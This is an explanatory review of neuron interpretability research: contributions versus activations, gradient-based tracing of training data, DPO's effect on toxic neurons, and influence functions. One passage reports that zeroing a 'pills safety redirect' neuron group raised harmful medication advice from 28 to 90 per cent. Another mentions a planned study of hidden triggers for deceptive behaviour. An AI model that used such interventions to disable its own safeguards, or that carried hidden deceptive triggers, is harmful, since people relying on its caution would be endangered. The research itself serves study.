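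In every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activations were. Contributions could also be negative, while ReLU keeps activations at zero or above. A highly active unit may therefore be lowering the score of the predicted class, which can't be determined from its activation. In the early layers, units with large positive contributions at some places in an image tended to have large negative contributions at others, but this tendency weakened in later layers.

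The researchers then trained one sparse autoencoder on contributions, to find groups of units that contribute together, and another on activations, to find groups that are active together. The contribution groups matched image classes more closely, especially in the middle layers. For the class "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the units, chosen from the two best-matching contribution groups, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Across all 1,000 classes, the researchers needed to remove fewer units to eliminate a class when they chose the units by contribution. This was partly to be expected, since they had measured contributions to the predicted class. Contribution groups also worked better than activation groups in an image transformer, although removing them had a weaker effect there.

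The same idea can improve the choice of example images. Concept Relevance Propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues developed for image networks, shows the images on which a unit is most relevant to an output rather than those on which it is most active. Relevance is the activation multiplied by a coefficient like RelP's ρ. An image with activation 10 and coefficient 0.1 has relevance 1, so it ranks below an image with activation 4 and coefficient 0.5, which has relevance 2. Because relevance depends on the output, a unit can have different examples for different classes. For the digit neuron that was highly active on 3s but had almost no net effect on the logit for 3, images of 3s would dominate the usual list but not a list ranked by relevance to that logit.

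Arora and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model 10,000 problems adding two numbers between 0 and 99, and used RelP to score each neuron's contribution to the answer. For each last digit, they found a neuron whose contribution clearly separated sums ending in that digit from all others. One neuron did this almost perfectly for sums ending in 1 (AUC 0.999), but Transluce's activation-based description of it was about the word "and" before lists. Another, for sums ending in 7, had a description about years such as 2017 and 1797, which at least hints at its role. Part of the difference is probably because Transluce used general text instead of addition problems. Activations on addition problems might have revealed the pattern too.

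In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ranked the same units by both kinds of evidence. These units, which they call "neurons", are single dimensions of an attention head's output, not MLP neurons. They gave five language models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two. They first identified the heads that mattered for this task, then ranked the dimensions within those heads.

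The first ranking used zero ablation and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. The second used information gain, which requires no intervention:

information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(b) · H(Y | b)

Here Y is the prompt type (a request for network information or an ordinary question), b is one of eight ranges of the unit's activation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half the prompts are of each type, H(Y) is 1 bit. The information gain is then 1 bit if the unit's activation range always determines the type, and 0 if its activation is unrelated to the type.

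| Model | Top unit by ablation and by information gain | AUC of the top ablation unit, original data | AUC of the same unit, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same unit | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different dimensions | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different dimensions | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different dimensions | 0.969 | 0.463 |

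The rankings agreed on the top unit in only one model. The AUC columns show how well a simple classifier could recognise prompts about network information from the activation of the top ablation unit. The classifier was often perfect on the original data, but on records from another source it was worse than guessing in three of the five models. Classifiers that used the full output of the selected heads reached an AUC of at least 0.971 on those records.

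Kadir and colleagues suggest that several dimensions carry overlapping versions of the same signal. If so, small differences could decide which dimension ranks first. Ablation also changed the unit at every position, while information gain used only the last position. The two rankings might agree more often for MLP neurons, which have their own nonlinearity, unlike these dimensions.

### Describing what drives a neuron and what it contributes to

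Since activations and contributions can point to different things, it makes sense to describe both. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do this automatically for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using RelP to calculate two sets of scores for each neuron in a given text:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to logit j = a · ∂(logit j)/∂a

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i. The input attributions show which earlier tokens drove the neuron's activation. The output contributions show which possible next tokens the neuron made more or less likely, including tokens that don't appear in the text. For our neuron at *milk*, *poured* might have a high input attribution, and *into* and *over* might have output contributions with opposite signs. The output contributions could include *coffee* if we measured them at *her*.

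Top-activating examples and vocabulary projection can miss such connections because they focus on the position where the neuron is active. Arora and colleagues call this locality bias. They calculated input attributions for 128 random neurons per layer on each neuron's 20 top-activating examples. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. They also looked for the first-layer neuron that contributed most to each correct next token. More than half the time, this neuron was at an earlier position than the prediction.

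ADAG then groups neurons with similar scores and describes each group twice, once for its inputs and once for its outputs. A language model writes 20 candidates for each description, and a simulator tests how well each one predicts the scores. The researchers compared the best candidates with a human expert's descriptions of eight groups of neurons involved in naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which gave the language model the advantage of 20 attempts. The average correlations for inputs were almost the same, 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For outputs, the language model averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65.

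The researchers also tested groups of neurons by ablation, setting one group at a time to zero. The model normally gave *Austin* a probability of 96.5 per cent. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised *Oklahoma* to 22.1 per cent. Zeroing a group labelled "capital city first token" made *Texas* the top answer. Zeroing most other groups had little effect, which could mean that they matter less than their scores suggest or that other neurons compensate.

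Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give dangerous advice about taking leftover pills. Without intervention, 28 per cent of 50 responses gave harmful advice. Setting a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88 per cent. Doubling the activations of another group, which responds to the word *ridiculous* in the prompt, raised it to 90 per cent. The share of incoherent responses also rose, from 5 per cent to 21 and 13 per cent respectively, so the interventions disrupted more than the model's caution about pills.

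## Can recorded weight changes show which training text shaped a neuron?

Ablation measures what a neuron does in a finished model but doesn't show how the neuron came to do it. With a record of how much each training text changed each weight, a researcher could look up which texts had moved the neuron's weights the most. In one experiment, researchers made such a record for a small model, with mixed results.

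### How one text changes a neuron

A neuron adds a · w_out to the output of the MLP, where a = σ(z) and z = w_in · x + b. Let δ be the gradient of a training text's loss with respect to that output at one position (called g in the first section). Each entry of δ is the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate of the output increases.

A small change in w_out changes the MLP's output by a times as much, so

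gradient for w_out = a · δ

The input weights affect the loss through a longer chain. Changing w_in changes z in proportion to x, changing z changes a at the rate σ′(z), and changing a changes the loss at the rate w_out · δ. Multiplying these together gives

gradient for w_in = σ′(z) · (w_out · δ) · x

Plain gradient descent subtracts each gradient, multiplied by the step size η, from the weights. The gradient for a whole text is the sum of these terms over all positions. A gated neuron has a similar formula for each of its two reading vectors.

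Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and a ReLU neuron has x = (1, 2), a = 2, w_out = (1, 0.5) and δ = (0.3, −0.1). With η = 0.1, the output weights change by −0.1 · 2 · (0.3, −0.1) = (−0.06, 0.02), which moves the neuron's output in a direction that lowers the loss. Since w_out · δ = 0.25 is positive, the neuron's output is raising the loss, so the input weights change by −0.1 · 0.25 · (1, 2) = (−0.025, −0.05). This lowers z by 0.125 the next time the neuron receives the same x, making it slightly less active.

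Both gradients are products, so a text changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron responds to it and the model makes an error that the neuron's output could affect. If z is negative, a ReLU neuron has a = 0 and σ′(z) = 0, so neither set of weights changes. If the model predicts the text almost perfectly, δ is close to zero and the weights barely change, however active the neuron is.

This is one reason the texts that activate a neuron most may not be the ones that shaped it. Suppose a neuron has activation 8 on a familiar phrase, where δ has length 0.05, and activation 1 on a surprising phrase, where δ has length 2. The size of the change in w_out is proportional to the activation times the length of δ, which is 0.4 for the familiar phrase and 2 for the surprising one. The surprising phrase changes w_out five times as much but would rank far below the familiar one in a list of top-activating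 examples.

### Reading a gradient as tokens

For the last MLP, δ has a simple form if we ignore the final normalisation. If t is the actual next token and p_k is the probability that the model gave to token k, then

δ = Σ p_k · u_k − u_t

where u_k is token k's vector in the unembedding. Subtracting a multiple of δ from w_out therefore adds some of the correct token's vector and removes some of the average vector of the tokens that the model expected. For a neuron with a positive activation, the update makes the correct token more likely.

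In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) used this property to translate gradients into words. They applied vocabulary projection to x for the input weights and to δ for the output weights. Because the update subtracts δ, they looked at the lowest-ranked tokens in δ's projection. They call an update "imprint and shift" because the input weights gain or lose a copy of the input, and the output weights shift towards the new target.

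One example used the gradient that would make GPT-2 Small complete "Obama grew up in" with *Paris*. In most layers, projecting δ onto the vocabulary gave *Paris* or related words such as *Macron*. Some projections in lower layers were harder to explain, as is usual with this method.

The method also makes large gradient matrices easier to inspect. A text of n tokens contributes one x and one δ per position, so the gradient of every neuron in a layer is a combination of the same n vectors. Katz and colleagues could therefore examine a few vectors instead of thousands of neurons. They confirmed this on 100 prompts in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, where the number of independent directions in the gradient equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5 per cent of the time in every layer except the last.

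They could also often change a model's answer without calculating δ, by adding the target token's vector to each neuron's output weights, scaled in proportion to the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt. This worked about as well as established editing methods on the prompt itself, but it generalised to paraphrases less well than ROME, one of those methods. The result supports their account of what an update does, but it concerns single edits to trained models. Ordinary training combines many texts over many steps, and later updates to a neuron may cancel or reinforce earlier ones.

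Even for one text, the words in a gradient can be misleading. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) used GPT-2 models to examine the training signal for *Wayne* in a sentence about the actor John Wayne. Part of that signal also reinforced *Rooney*, *Bruce* and *Detroit*, which relate to other Waynes (a footballer, Batman and a county in Michigan). These words have nothing to do with the sentence, so finding a word in a gradient doesn't show that the model encountered it in training.

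### An experiment that recorded every change

Robert Krzyzanowski recorded a whole training run while at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and reported the results in the Alignment Forum post *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023). The model had three layers and 12.2 million parameters, with a 200-dimensional residual stream and 200 neurons in each MLP. He trained it on five passes through WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using 35-token passages.

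At first, Krzyzanowski recorded the total change from each batch of 20 passages. He found no visible relationship between the changes and the texts, so he separated the contributions:

Δw = Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw₂₀

Each term is −η ÷ 20 times the gradient for one passage. This is exact because the experiment used plain gradient descent. A weight's terms over the whole run add up to the difference between its first and last values. The record filled 882 gigabytes, even though it left out the embedding and unembedding, which contain most of the model's parameters.

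Krzyzanowski then looked for passages that had caused unusually large changes. The analysis had four steps:

1. In each training step, keep only the 1,000 largest changes, ignoring their sign. This is about 0.13 per cent of the recorded weights.
2. For each weight, collect the passages responsible for its large changes.
3. Find tokens that are unusually common in those passages. A token has to occur at least 20 times and be among the top 100 by relative frequency, meaning its share of the collected text divided by its share of all the training text. The three most common of these count as notable.
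4. Group weights that belong to the same column of a weight matrix, treat each column as a neuron, and test the notable tokens by zero ablation.

The third step came from trial and error. Ranking tokens by relative frequency alone gave rare fragments such as *gy* and *krist*, while ranking them by count gave *the*, commas and full stops. The combined rule produced more coherent lists. For one weight in the last layer, *slam*, *finals*, *scoring* and *federer* were unusually frequent in the passages, with *slam* about ten times as frequent as in the training text overall.

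For the ablation test, Krzyzanowski ran the model with and without a neuron on the passages associated with that neuron. For each token, he took the cases in which it was the model's top prediction before or after ablation, and calculated how often the top prediction changed.

| Unit | Layer | Examples of notable tokens | Cases in which the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | Last | *war* | 130 of 232 (56%) |
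| 78 | Last | *season* | 18 of 130 (14%) |
| 78 | Last | *game* | 28 of 211 (13%) |
| 181 | Last | *number* | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| 173 | Last | *first* | 126 of 330 (38%) |
| 156 | First | *american* | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Unit 96 became a neuron for "war", unit 78 for sports and unit 181 for quantities. Ablating unit 181 also changed many predictions involving *few*, *single* and *large*, words that had not stood out in the training record. Unit 173 was highly polysemantic, but the record covered it well. Ablating it changed predictions involving 28 different tokens, 18 of which were already on the list of notable tokens.

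The method failed on unit 156. Ablating it changed predictions involving 330 tokens. Only eight of these tokens were notable, and most of the eight were digits. When Krzyzanowski sorted the 330 tokens by how often the prediction changed, the first notable one came after more than 100 others.

The analysis flagged 46 units and linked 23 of them, all in the last layer, to specific tokens. The gradient formula may explain why. In the last MLP, δ at each position depends only on the error in predicting the next token. In earlier layers, it also depends on errors at later positions, because attention can carry the neuron's output forward. The words that caused a change may then be far from the position where the neuron was active.

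Krzyzanowski's notes describe four of the 23 links as clear, seven as somewhat clear, and many of the others as light, weak or partial.

### What the "war" neuron does

In all five published examples, the "war neuron" kept the model from predicting *war*, although its name suggests the opposite. The intact model predicted the marker for an unknown word each time, and the ablated model predicted *war*. The correct next words were *english*, *ship*, *country*, *wash* and *deaths*.

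According to the post, predictions typically changed in this direction. If all 130 did, *war* was the top prediction 102 times in this sample for the intact model and 232 times for the ablated model. The neuron might lower the logit of *war*, raise the logit of the unknown-word marker, or both. A change in the top prediction doesn't show which, because it depends only on which logit is higher. If the neuron mainly promotes the unknown-word marker, removing the neuron would leave the model's second-ranked prediction on top, and in passages about history that would often be *war*.

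In the examples for *season*, *game* and *number*, ablation likewise made the word the top prediction. In all five examples for *number*, the preceding word was *a* and the correct next word was something else, such as *tour* or *million*. The unit seems to have stopped the model from predicting *number* after *a* too often.

An analysis of the training record can't detect this difference if it ignores the sign of each change. Suppose a neuron is active at *the* in a text about a battle. If the next word is *war* and the model gave it a low probability, the update moves w_out towards the vector for *war*. If the model expected *war* and the next word is *ship*, the update moves w_out away from that vector. Texts about wars can often cause both kinds of update, and both produce large changes.

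A simple way to keep the sign would have been to add up the recorded changes to a neuron's output weights and take the dot product of the total with the vector for *war*. A negative result would mean that training had made the neuron suppress the word. But the total is just the difference between the final and initial weights, so projecting the final weights onto the vocabulary might have shown much the same thing without any record of training.

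### Could activations have found it?

Krzyzanowski reports that he could not find these neurons from activations alone. He concludes that the training record adds information to the analysis of a finished model. He compared unit 96's activations on *war* with its activations on other common words and with the activations of neighbouring units. The distributions overlapped, and unit 96 was not among the units with the highest or lowest average activation on *war*.

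The post doesn't specify whether "on war" means positions where *war* is the current token or the next one. A neuron can affect the prediction of *war* only before the word appears, and in all five published examples the current token was *the*. If the comparison used positions where *war* was the current token, those positions were one token too late. Someone could miss the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large in the same way, by looking only at the highlighted words.

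Comparing averages is also a weak test. A neuron that is active only in certain contexts, such as after *the* in text about military history, could have an unremarkable average. Krzyzanowski did not give an explainer model the neuron's top-activating passages, or test whether the neuron was active where ablation changed the prediction. His simple search through activations failed, but a better one might have worked.

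There is also some doubt about which units he compared. PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, stores a layer's weights with one row per output and one column per input. The names of the weight matrices in the post match PyTorch's standard transformer layer. Most of the settings also match PyTorch's *Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling with nn.Transformer and TorchText*, an official tutorial that uses the same dataset, layer size, passage length and learning rate. If the experiment used this layout, a column means something different in each of the MLP's two matrices:

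- In the second matrix, column 96 contains the output weights of neuron 96. Setting it to zero is the same as zero ablation of that neuron.
- In the first matrix, column 78 contains the weights through which all 200 neurons read coordinate 78 of the residual stream. Setting it to zero stops every neuron in the layer from reading that coordinate.

The "war" neuron is a real neuron because it is in the second matrix, but the "sports neuron" is in the first, so it is probably a coordinate of the residual stream. Of the 23 units linked to tokens, 17 are in the second matrix and six in the first. The post appears to count both kinds of unit as MLP neurons. It describes 23 units as 1.92 per cent of the MLP neurons, which implies a total of about 1,200. Three layers of 200 neurons make only 600, but six matrices with 200 columns each make 1,200.

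The confusion may extend to the activation comparison. The post lists activations separately for the two matrices, under the labels L3.1 and L3.2. If these are the outputs of each matrix, L3.2 N96 is a coordinate of the MLP's output, calculated from row 96 of the second matrix. The activation of the neuron whose weights are in column 96 would be listed under L3.1 N96. In that case, Krzyzanowski compared the activations of a different unit from the one he ablated.

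### Missing controls

The post reports no ablations of randomly chosen neurons, so it's hard to tell how surprising the matches are. Words such as *song*, *film*, *game* and *season* are common in WikiText2, and several appear on the lists for more than one unit. The final step of the token rule favours common words, so some matches could occur by chance. For unit 96, predictions involving *film* changed about as often as those involving *war*, at 57 per cent, but the post's table doesn't mark *film* as notable.

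A useful control would apply the same test to random neurons and to neurons chosen by activation. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) includes this kind of comparison, although it scores neurons by gradients in a trained model, not by recorded weight changes. It edits selected neurons to remove hazardous knowledge. On a test of that knowledge, where lower is better, the edited model scored 30.1 with random neurons, 27.4 with neurons chosen by activation and 24.4 with neurons chosen by gradient. On this task, gradients provided information that activation size alone did not.

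The same comparison suggests an improvement to the training record. Calculating gradients from each token's own loss gave 24.4, while an approximation based on the summed loss of the whole text gave 25.9. Krzyzanowski's record has one sum for every 35 tokens, so the word that appears unusually often in a passage may not be the one whose prediction caused the change. Separating the sum by position would show whether the change came from predicting *war* or another word in the passage.

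Texts can also have similar gradients for reasons other than their topic. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared the gradients of the answers across eight language models. After a correction for noise, the gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same answer format, and about zero for the same benchmark with different answer formats.

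These were gradients of the whole transformer on question-answering data, so the result may not hold for single neurons or encyclopedia articles. But a similar confusion is possible in WikiText2, because articles about sport contain many scores, dates and lists of results. If these caused the large changes in a neuron's weights, *season* and *game* would still be unusually common in the passages, and the neuron would look like a sports neuron.

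### Learning that is spread over many weights

Looking for the largest weight changes assumes that important learning is concentrated in a few weights, which Krzyzanowski points out may be wrong. If a feature is a direction that involves every neuron in a layer, training could build it through small changes to all of them, and no single change would stand out.

Suppose 10,000 weights each change by 0.001, and one other weight changes by 0.02. The search for outliers would find only the change of 0.02. But if each weight multiplies an input of 1 and every change raises the same logit, the small changes together add 10 to the logit and the large one adds 0.02.

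Research on preference training shows that real changes can be spread this widely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses to make it more likely to give the preferred one. Andrew Lee and colleagues had suggested that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by reducing the activations of a few "toxic neurons", whose output weights promote insults and swear words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024).

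They selected the 256 neurons in each model whose output weights were most similar to a direction associated with toxic text. Then they set only these neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, and measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

| Model | Share of DPO's effect from 256 toxic neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% |
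| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

Earlier versions of the study gave different figures. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a workshop abstract, attributed 31.8 per cent of the reduction to toxic neurons that DPO had deactivated, and *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* put the share at 4.9 per cent. Both measured how much the neurons' outputs moved along the toxic direction, whereas the latest version measures the toxicity of the generated text. The share depends on the model and the method, but in every version most of the reduction came from outside these neurons.

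DPO barely changed the weights. The cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights before and after training was 0.99. But small changes throughout the network altered the activations of all the MLP neurons. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the rest moved towards it, so the reduction was the net result of many opposing changes.

Yang and colleagues then divided the neurons that had moved away from the toxic direction into four groups. Giving all four groups their new activations lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, and almost as much in the other two models. The four groups contain about half of all MLP neurons and exclude those that moved the other way, so the strong effect is unsurprising. The result still confirms that the reduction doesn't depend on a handful of neurons.

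Fine-tuning may spread its changes more widely than training from scratch, because DPO penalises large departures from the original model. The study therefore doesn't rule out that pretraining creates some neurons through large, concentrated changes. But finding no outliers is weak evidence that a text had no effect.

One alternative is to look for patterns across many weights. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) breaks the gradients of a fine-tuning dataset into shared directions, each contributing to only some documents' gradients. The clearest directions corresponded to recognisable types of task, and adding them to the model's weights could strengthen or weaken the corresponding behaviour. This method can detect learning that is not visible in any single weight, but it describes a direction in the space of all the weights, so it doesn't explain an individual neuron.

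### Changes that training later undoes

A recorded change shows how a text affected the weights at the time, but later training may undo that effect. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested for this by training 32 versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, four for each of eight random seeds. For each seed, one model trained normally and the other three were identical to it until step 200 of 9,536, when the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch with a row containing a passage of 194 tokens about a real musician, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters.

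Fifty steps later, models trained on one of the two prose passages predicted it better than models trained on the other. The advantage was 0.044 nats (a unit of loss) for the real musician and 0.039 for the invented person. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect an advantage for either. For the invented person, the test could have detected a difference of 0.025 nats, so most of the initial effect had probably disappeared. For the real musician, the smallest detectable difference was 0.079 nats, larger than the original effect, so that result is inconclusive.

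The difference in weights lasted to the end of training, when the distance between a model that had received the extra row and its normal twin was up to 44 per cent of the distance between models with different seeds. The extra row had slightly altered every later update, and these differences had accumulated, but the two models performed almost equally well on new text.

A text's recorded share of a weight's change is therefore not the same as the difference it made to the finished neuron, even when the record is complete. Krzyzanowski's sum correctly divides the total change among the texts, but removing one text would also change the contributions of every text after it. The passage in this experiment appeared once, near the start of training. Text that recurs throughout training, like the many WikiText2 passages about wars, is more likely to have a lasting effect.

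### The cost of a complete record

A record that stores every text's effect on every weight grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. Krzyzanowski estimates the cost for a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 700 billion tokens in passages of 1,000:

175 billion weights × 700 million passages × 4 bytes = 490 exabytes

That is 490 million terabytes, more than 500 million times the size of his own record. He considers this within reach of the largest database systems and expects compression to reduce it considerably, but it would still add enormously to the cost of training.

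The gradient formulas make it possible to store less than the full gradient. For each position, x, δ, and two numbers per neuron, a and σ′(z) · (w_out · δ), are enough to compute the gradients of all the MLP's input and output weights. In a model the size of GPT-3, with 12,288 residual coordinates and 49,152 neurons per layer, each layer's MLP has about 1.2 billion weights. For a 1,000-token passage, the stored vectors for each layer would contain about 123 million numbers, roughly a tenth as many.

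Other projects compress the gradients themselves. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) calculates gradients only for the last layer and projects them to far fewer dimensions. This roughly preserves similarities between texts, but each stored number mixes many weights, so a researcher can no longer tell what happened to one neuron. Keeping only the largest changes would save even more space but lose any learning that consists of many small ones.

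Developers also usually train large models with Adam, an algorithm that rescales each weight's update using averages of earlier gradients. The change caused by one text then depends partly on the texts before it, so the simple division of each step into separate contributions is no longer exact.

Krzyzanowski later received a grant to apply the method to larger models. He reported on Manifund's page *scaling training process transparency* that he had run into an engineering bottleneck and by 2024 was working mainly on other projects. He planned to spend the money on a related study of how hidden triggers for deceptive behaviour form during fine-tuning. For most existing models, nobody kept a record of each text's contribution, and making one now would mean repeating the training run.

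## Can the training data behind a neuron be traced without recording the whole run?

Two other methods estimate the effect of training text after training, without a complete record of how the parameters changed. Influence functions need the training data and saved copies of the model, while susceptibilities need only the model and a sample of text similar to the training data. Researchers have tested both mainly on attention heads, which have far more weights than a single neuron.

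### What if one example counted slightly more?

The most direct way to find out how a training example affected a model is to remove it and retrain. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually infeasible because every example would need its own training run. Influence functions, which come from statistics, instead estimate what would happen if one example were given slightly more weight.

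Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise R, the average loss over all examples. We now add the loss L(d) of one training text d, multiplied by a small number ε. The minimum moves by Δθ, and at the new minimum the gradient of the combined loss is zero:

∇R(θ + Δθ) + ε ∇L(d) = 0

The gradient of R was zero at the old minimum. For a small Δθ, it changes by about H Δθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for Δθ gives

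Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

If f is any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights, its rate of change as ε grows is

influence of d on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

In most studies, f is the loss on a test text, so a negative influence means that giving d more weight would improve the prediction of that text.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Suppose a model has two weights, the average loss has curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the gradient of L(d) is 1 for both. A step of plain gradient descent on d would move both weights by the same amount, but under the formula the first moves by −0.1ε and the second by −10ε. The first barely moves because changing it would quickly raise the loss on other examples.

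For a language model, the exact Hessian is far too large to compute. One MLP weight matrix in GPT-2 Small has about 2.4 million entries (768 × 3,072), so its Hessian would have about 5.6 trillion. Researchers usually use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each weight matrix separately and assumes that the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. Under these assumptions, two much smaller matrices determine the Hessian. One describes how the inputs vary together, and the other describes how the output gradients vary together. For the GPT-2 matrix, these two have about 10 million entries in total. Inverting them is enough to invert the approximation.

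The independence assumption gives reasonable directions but often the wrong curvature along them. EK-FAC therefore keeps the directions and remeasures the curvature using the gradients of real examples.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use EK-FAC for this purpose, on language models with at least 810 million parameters. The researchers compared their estimates with how the finished model would change if training continued with one example weighted more heavily and a penalty for moving far from the original. This is a simpler target than the result of retraining from scratch, which they did not test.

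The derivation also assumes that training reaches a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neither is true of large neural networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that the same data can produce different models, depending on the random initial weights and batch order. They show that influence functions can be justified without the curvature assumption if the aim is to predict how the data affects the distribution of possible models.

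That result doesn't guarantee accurate estimates in practice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of deleting or reweighting the examples. Differentiating through the training steps is more faithful, but *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that this requires several checkpoints from the run. Influence scores are therefore best treated as predictions that can be tested by retraining.

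### Influence on one part of a model

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, made two changes to the formula so that it would apply to one unit of a model. They replaced the test loss with a probe function f, which measures how well the unit performs its supposed role, and they restricted the calculation to the unit's own weights, C:

influence of d on the unit = −∇_C f · H_C⁻¹ ∇_C L(d)

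Their main tests concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If *A B* occurred earlier in a text and *A* occurs again, an induction head raises the probability of *B*. The probe function summed the head's direct contributions to the logits of the correct next tokens on random sequences that repeat. The researchers also studied heads that attend to the previous token, using the average attention to that token as the probe function.

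They trained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and looked for influential texts in the period when the heads formed. For the induction head in the smallest model, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which covered about a million training samples. They selected the 100,000 samples with the highest scores, just under 10 per cent of the total. In one experiment, they trained the model again but ignored the gradients of these samples. In another, they added extra copies of the samples.

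Ignoring the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the formation of the heads, and repeating them sped it up. Doing the same with random samples made almost no difference. This is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible texts, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect on the heads.

However, the models eventually reached similar induction scores with or without the intervention. The score still rose when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the samples from part of this period. The top 10 per cent of positively influential samples contributed up to half of the total positive influence, but the head didn't depend on any particular small set of texts. Chen and colleagues conclude that such heads result from the training data as a whole, and that the influential samples mostly determine how quickly the heads form.

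Many of the top samples were repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, database entries and a string that repeated *Aczg*. Repeated short sequences explained only part of their effect. Random samples matched for repeated two- and three-token sequences, topic and other properties helped less than the samples chosen by influence.

The samples chosen for one induction head in Pythia-14M also had high scores for the other induction heads, while their scores for most of the remaining heads were about ten times lower. In Pythia-160M, an intervention lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. The training text may therefore shape a function that several units can perform, and which unit performs it can change. If this also happens with neurons, the texts traced to one neuron may have shaped a whole group of them.

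The method needs less storage than a full record of weight changes, but it needs the training data and a checkpoint from the right period. Chen and colleagues trained the Pythia models themselves because the public checkpoints were too far apart. Calculating the scores took 11.6 GPU-hours for Pythia-14M and 384 for OLMo-2-7B, which is about 500 times larger. The researchers did not retrain the OLMo models, so the causal evidence comes only from small models.

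### The version for neurons

Chen and colleagues specify how to apply their method to MLP neurons, but all their retraining tests concern attention heads. For a neuron, C consists of the neuron's input and output weights, and the probe function is its activation on chosen trigger texts.

The neuron's activation on a trigger is σ(w_in · x′ + b), where x′ is the residual stream at that position. This activation doesn't depend on the neuron's output weights, which affect only later layers. Since EK-FAC treats the input and output matrices separately, the output weights would contribute nothing to the score. The score could therefore identify texts that changed what activates the neuron, but not texts that changed which tokens it promotes.

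If we also ignore the Hessian, we can use the gradient for w_in from the previous section. For one position in the training text d, the influence on the trigger's activation is

−σ′(z′) · σ′(z) · (w_out · δ) · (x · x′)

where x, z and δ belong to the training text, and x′ and z′ to the trigger. A text raises the activation on the trigger if a more active neuron would have lowered the text's loss and the two residual streams point in similar directions.

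In the earlier numerical example, x = (1, 2) and w_out · δ = 0.25. Suppose a ReLU neuron is active on this text and on two possible triggers. For the trigger x′ = (2, 1), x · x′ is 4, so the influence is −1. For x′ = (2, −1), x · x′ and the influence are both 0. The text changes the neuron's weights in the same way in both cases, but it looks important for the first trigger and irrelevant for the second.

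Triggers taken from a list of top-activating examples will therefore lead to the training data behind the neuron's responses to those examples. For our neuron at *milk*, sentences about pouring milk might lead to texts that taught it to respond to liquids. If the neuron is polysemantic and the triggers cover only one of its meanings, the method could miss the texts behind the others.

A different probe function could include the neuron's output weights, such as the neuron's direct term in a token's logit, a · (w_out · u_t), whose gradient with respect to w_out is a · u_t. With *into* as the token, the score would also depend on texts that moved the output weights towards or away from *into*. This resembles the probe function for induction heads. When Chen and colleagues replaced that function with one based only on where the head attends, the selected samples had a weaker effect on training.

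Both versions would leave out indirect effects. A text can change what a neuron responds to by changing earlier layers, even if the neuron's own weights stay the same. Chen and colleagues deliberately exclude these effects because summing them over all the paths into a unit would add a lot of noise.

### Susceptibilities

We can ask how a component would respond if a certain kind of text became slightly more common, rather than which examples shaped it. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility describes how a weak magnetic field changes its magnetisation.

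A per-token susceptibility concerns one component and one token in its context. The definition is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here L is the model's average loss on general text, ℓ is its loss on the chosen token, and φ is the rise in L when only the component's weights vary. The covariance measures whether φ and ℓ − L tend to rise and fall together across many slightly different versions of the model.

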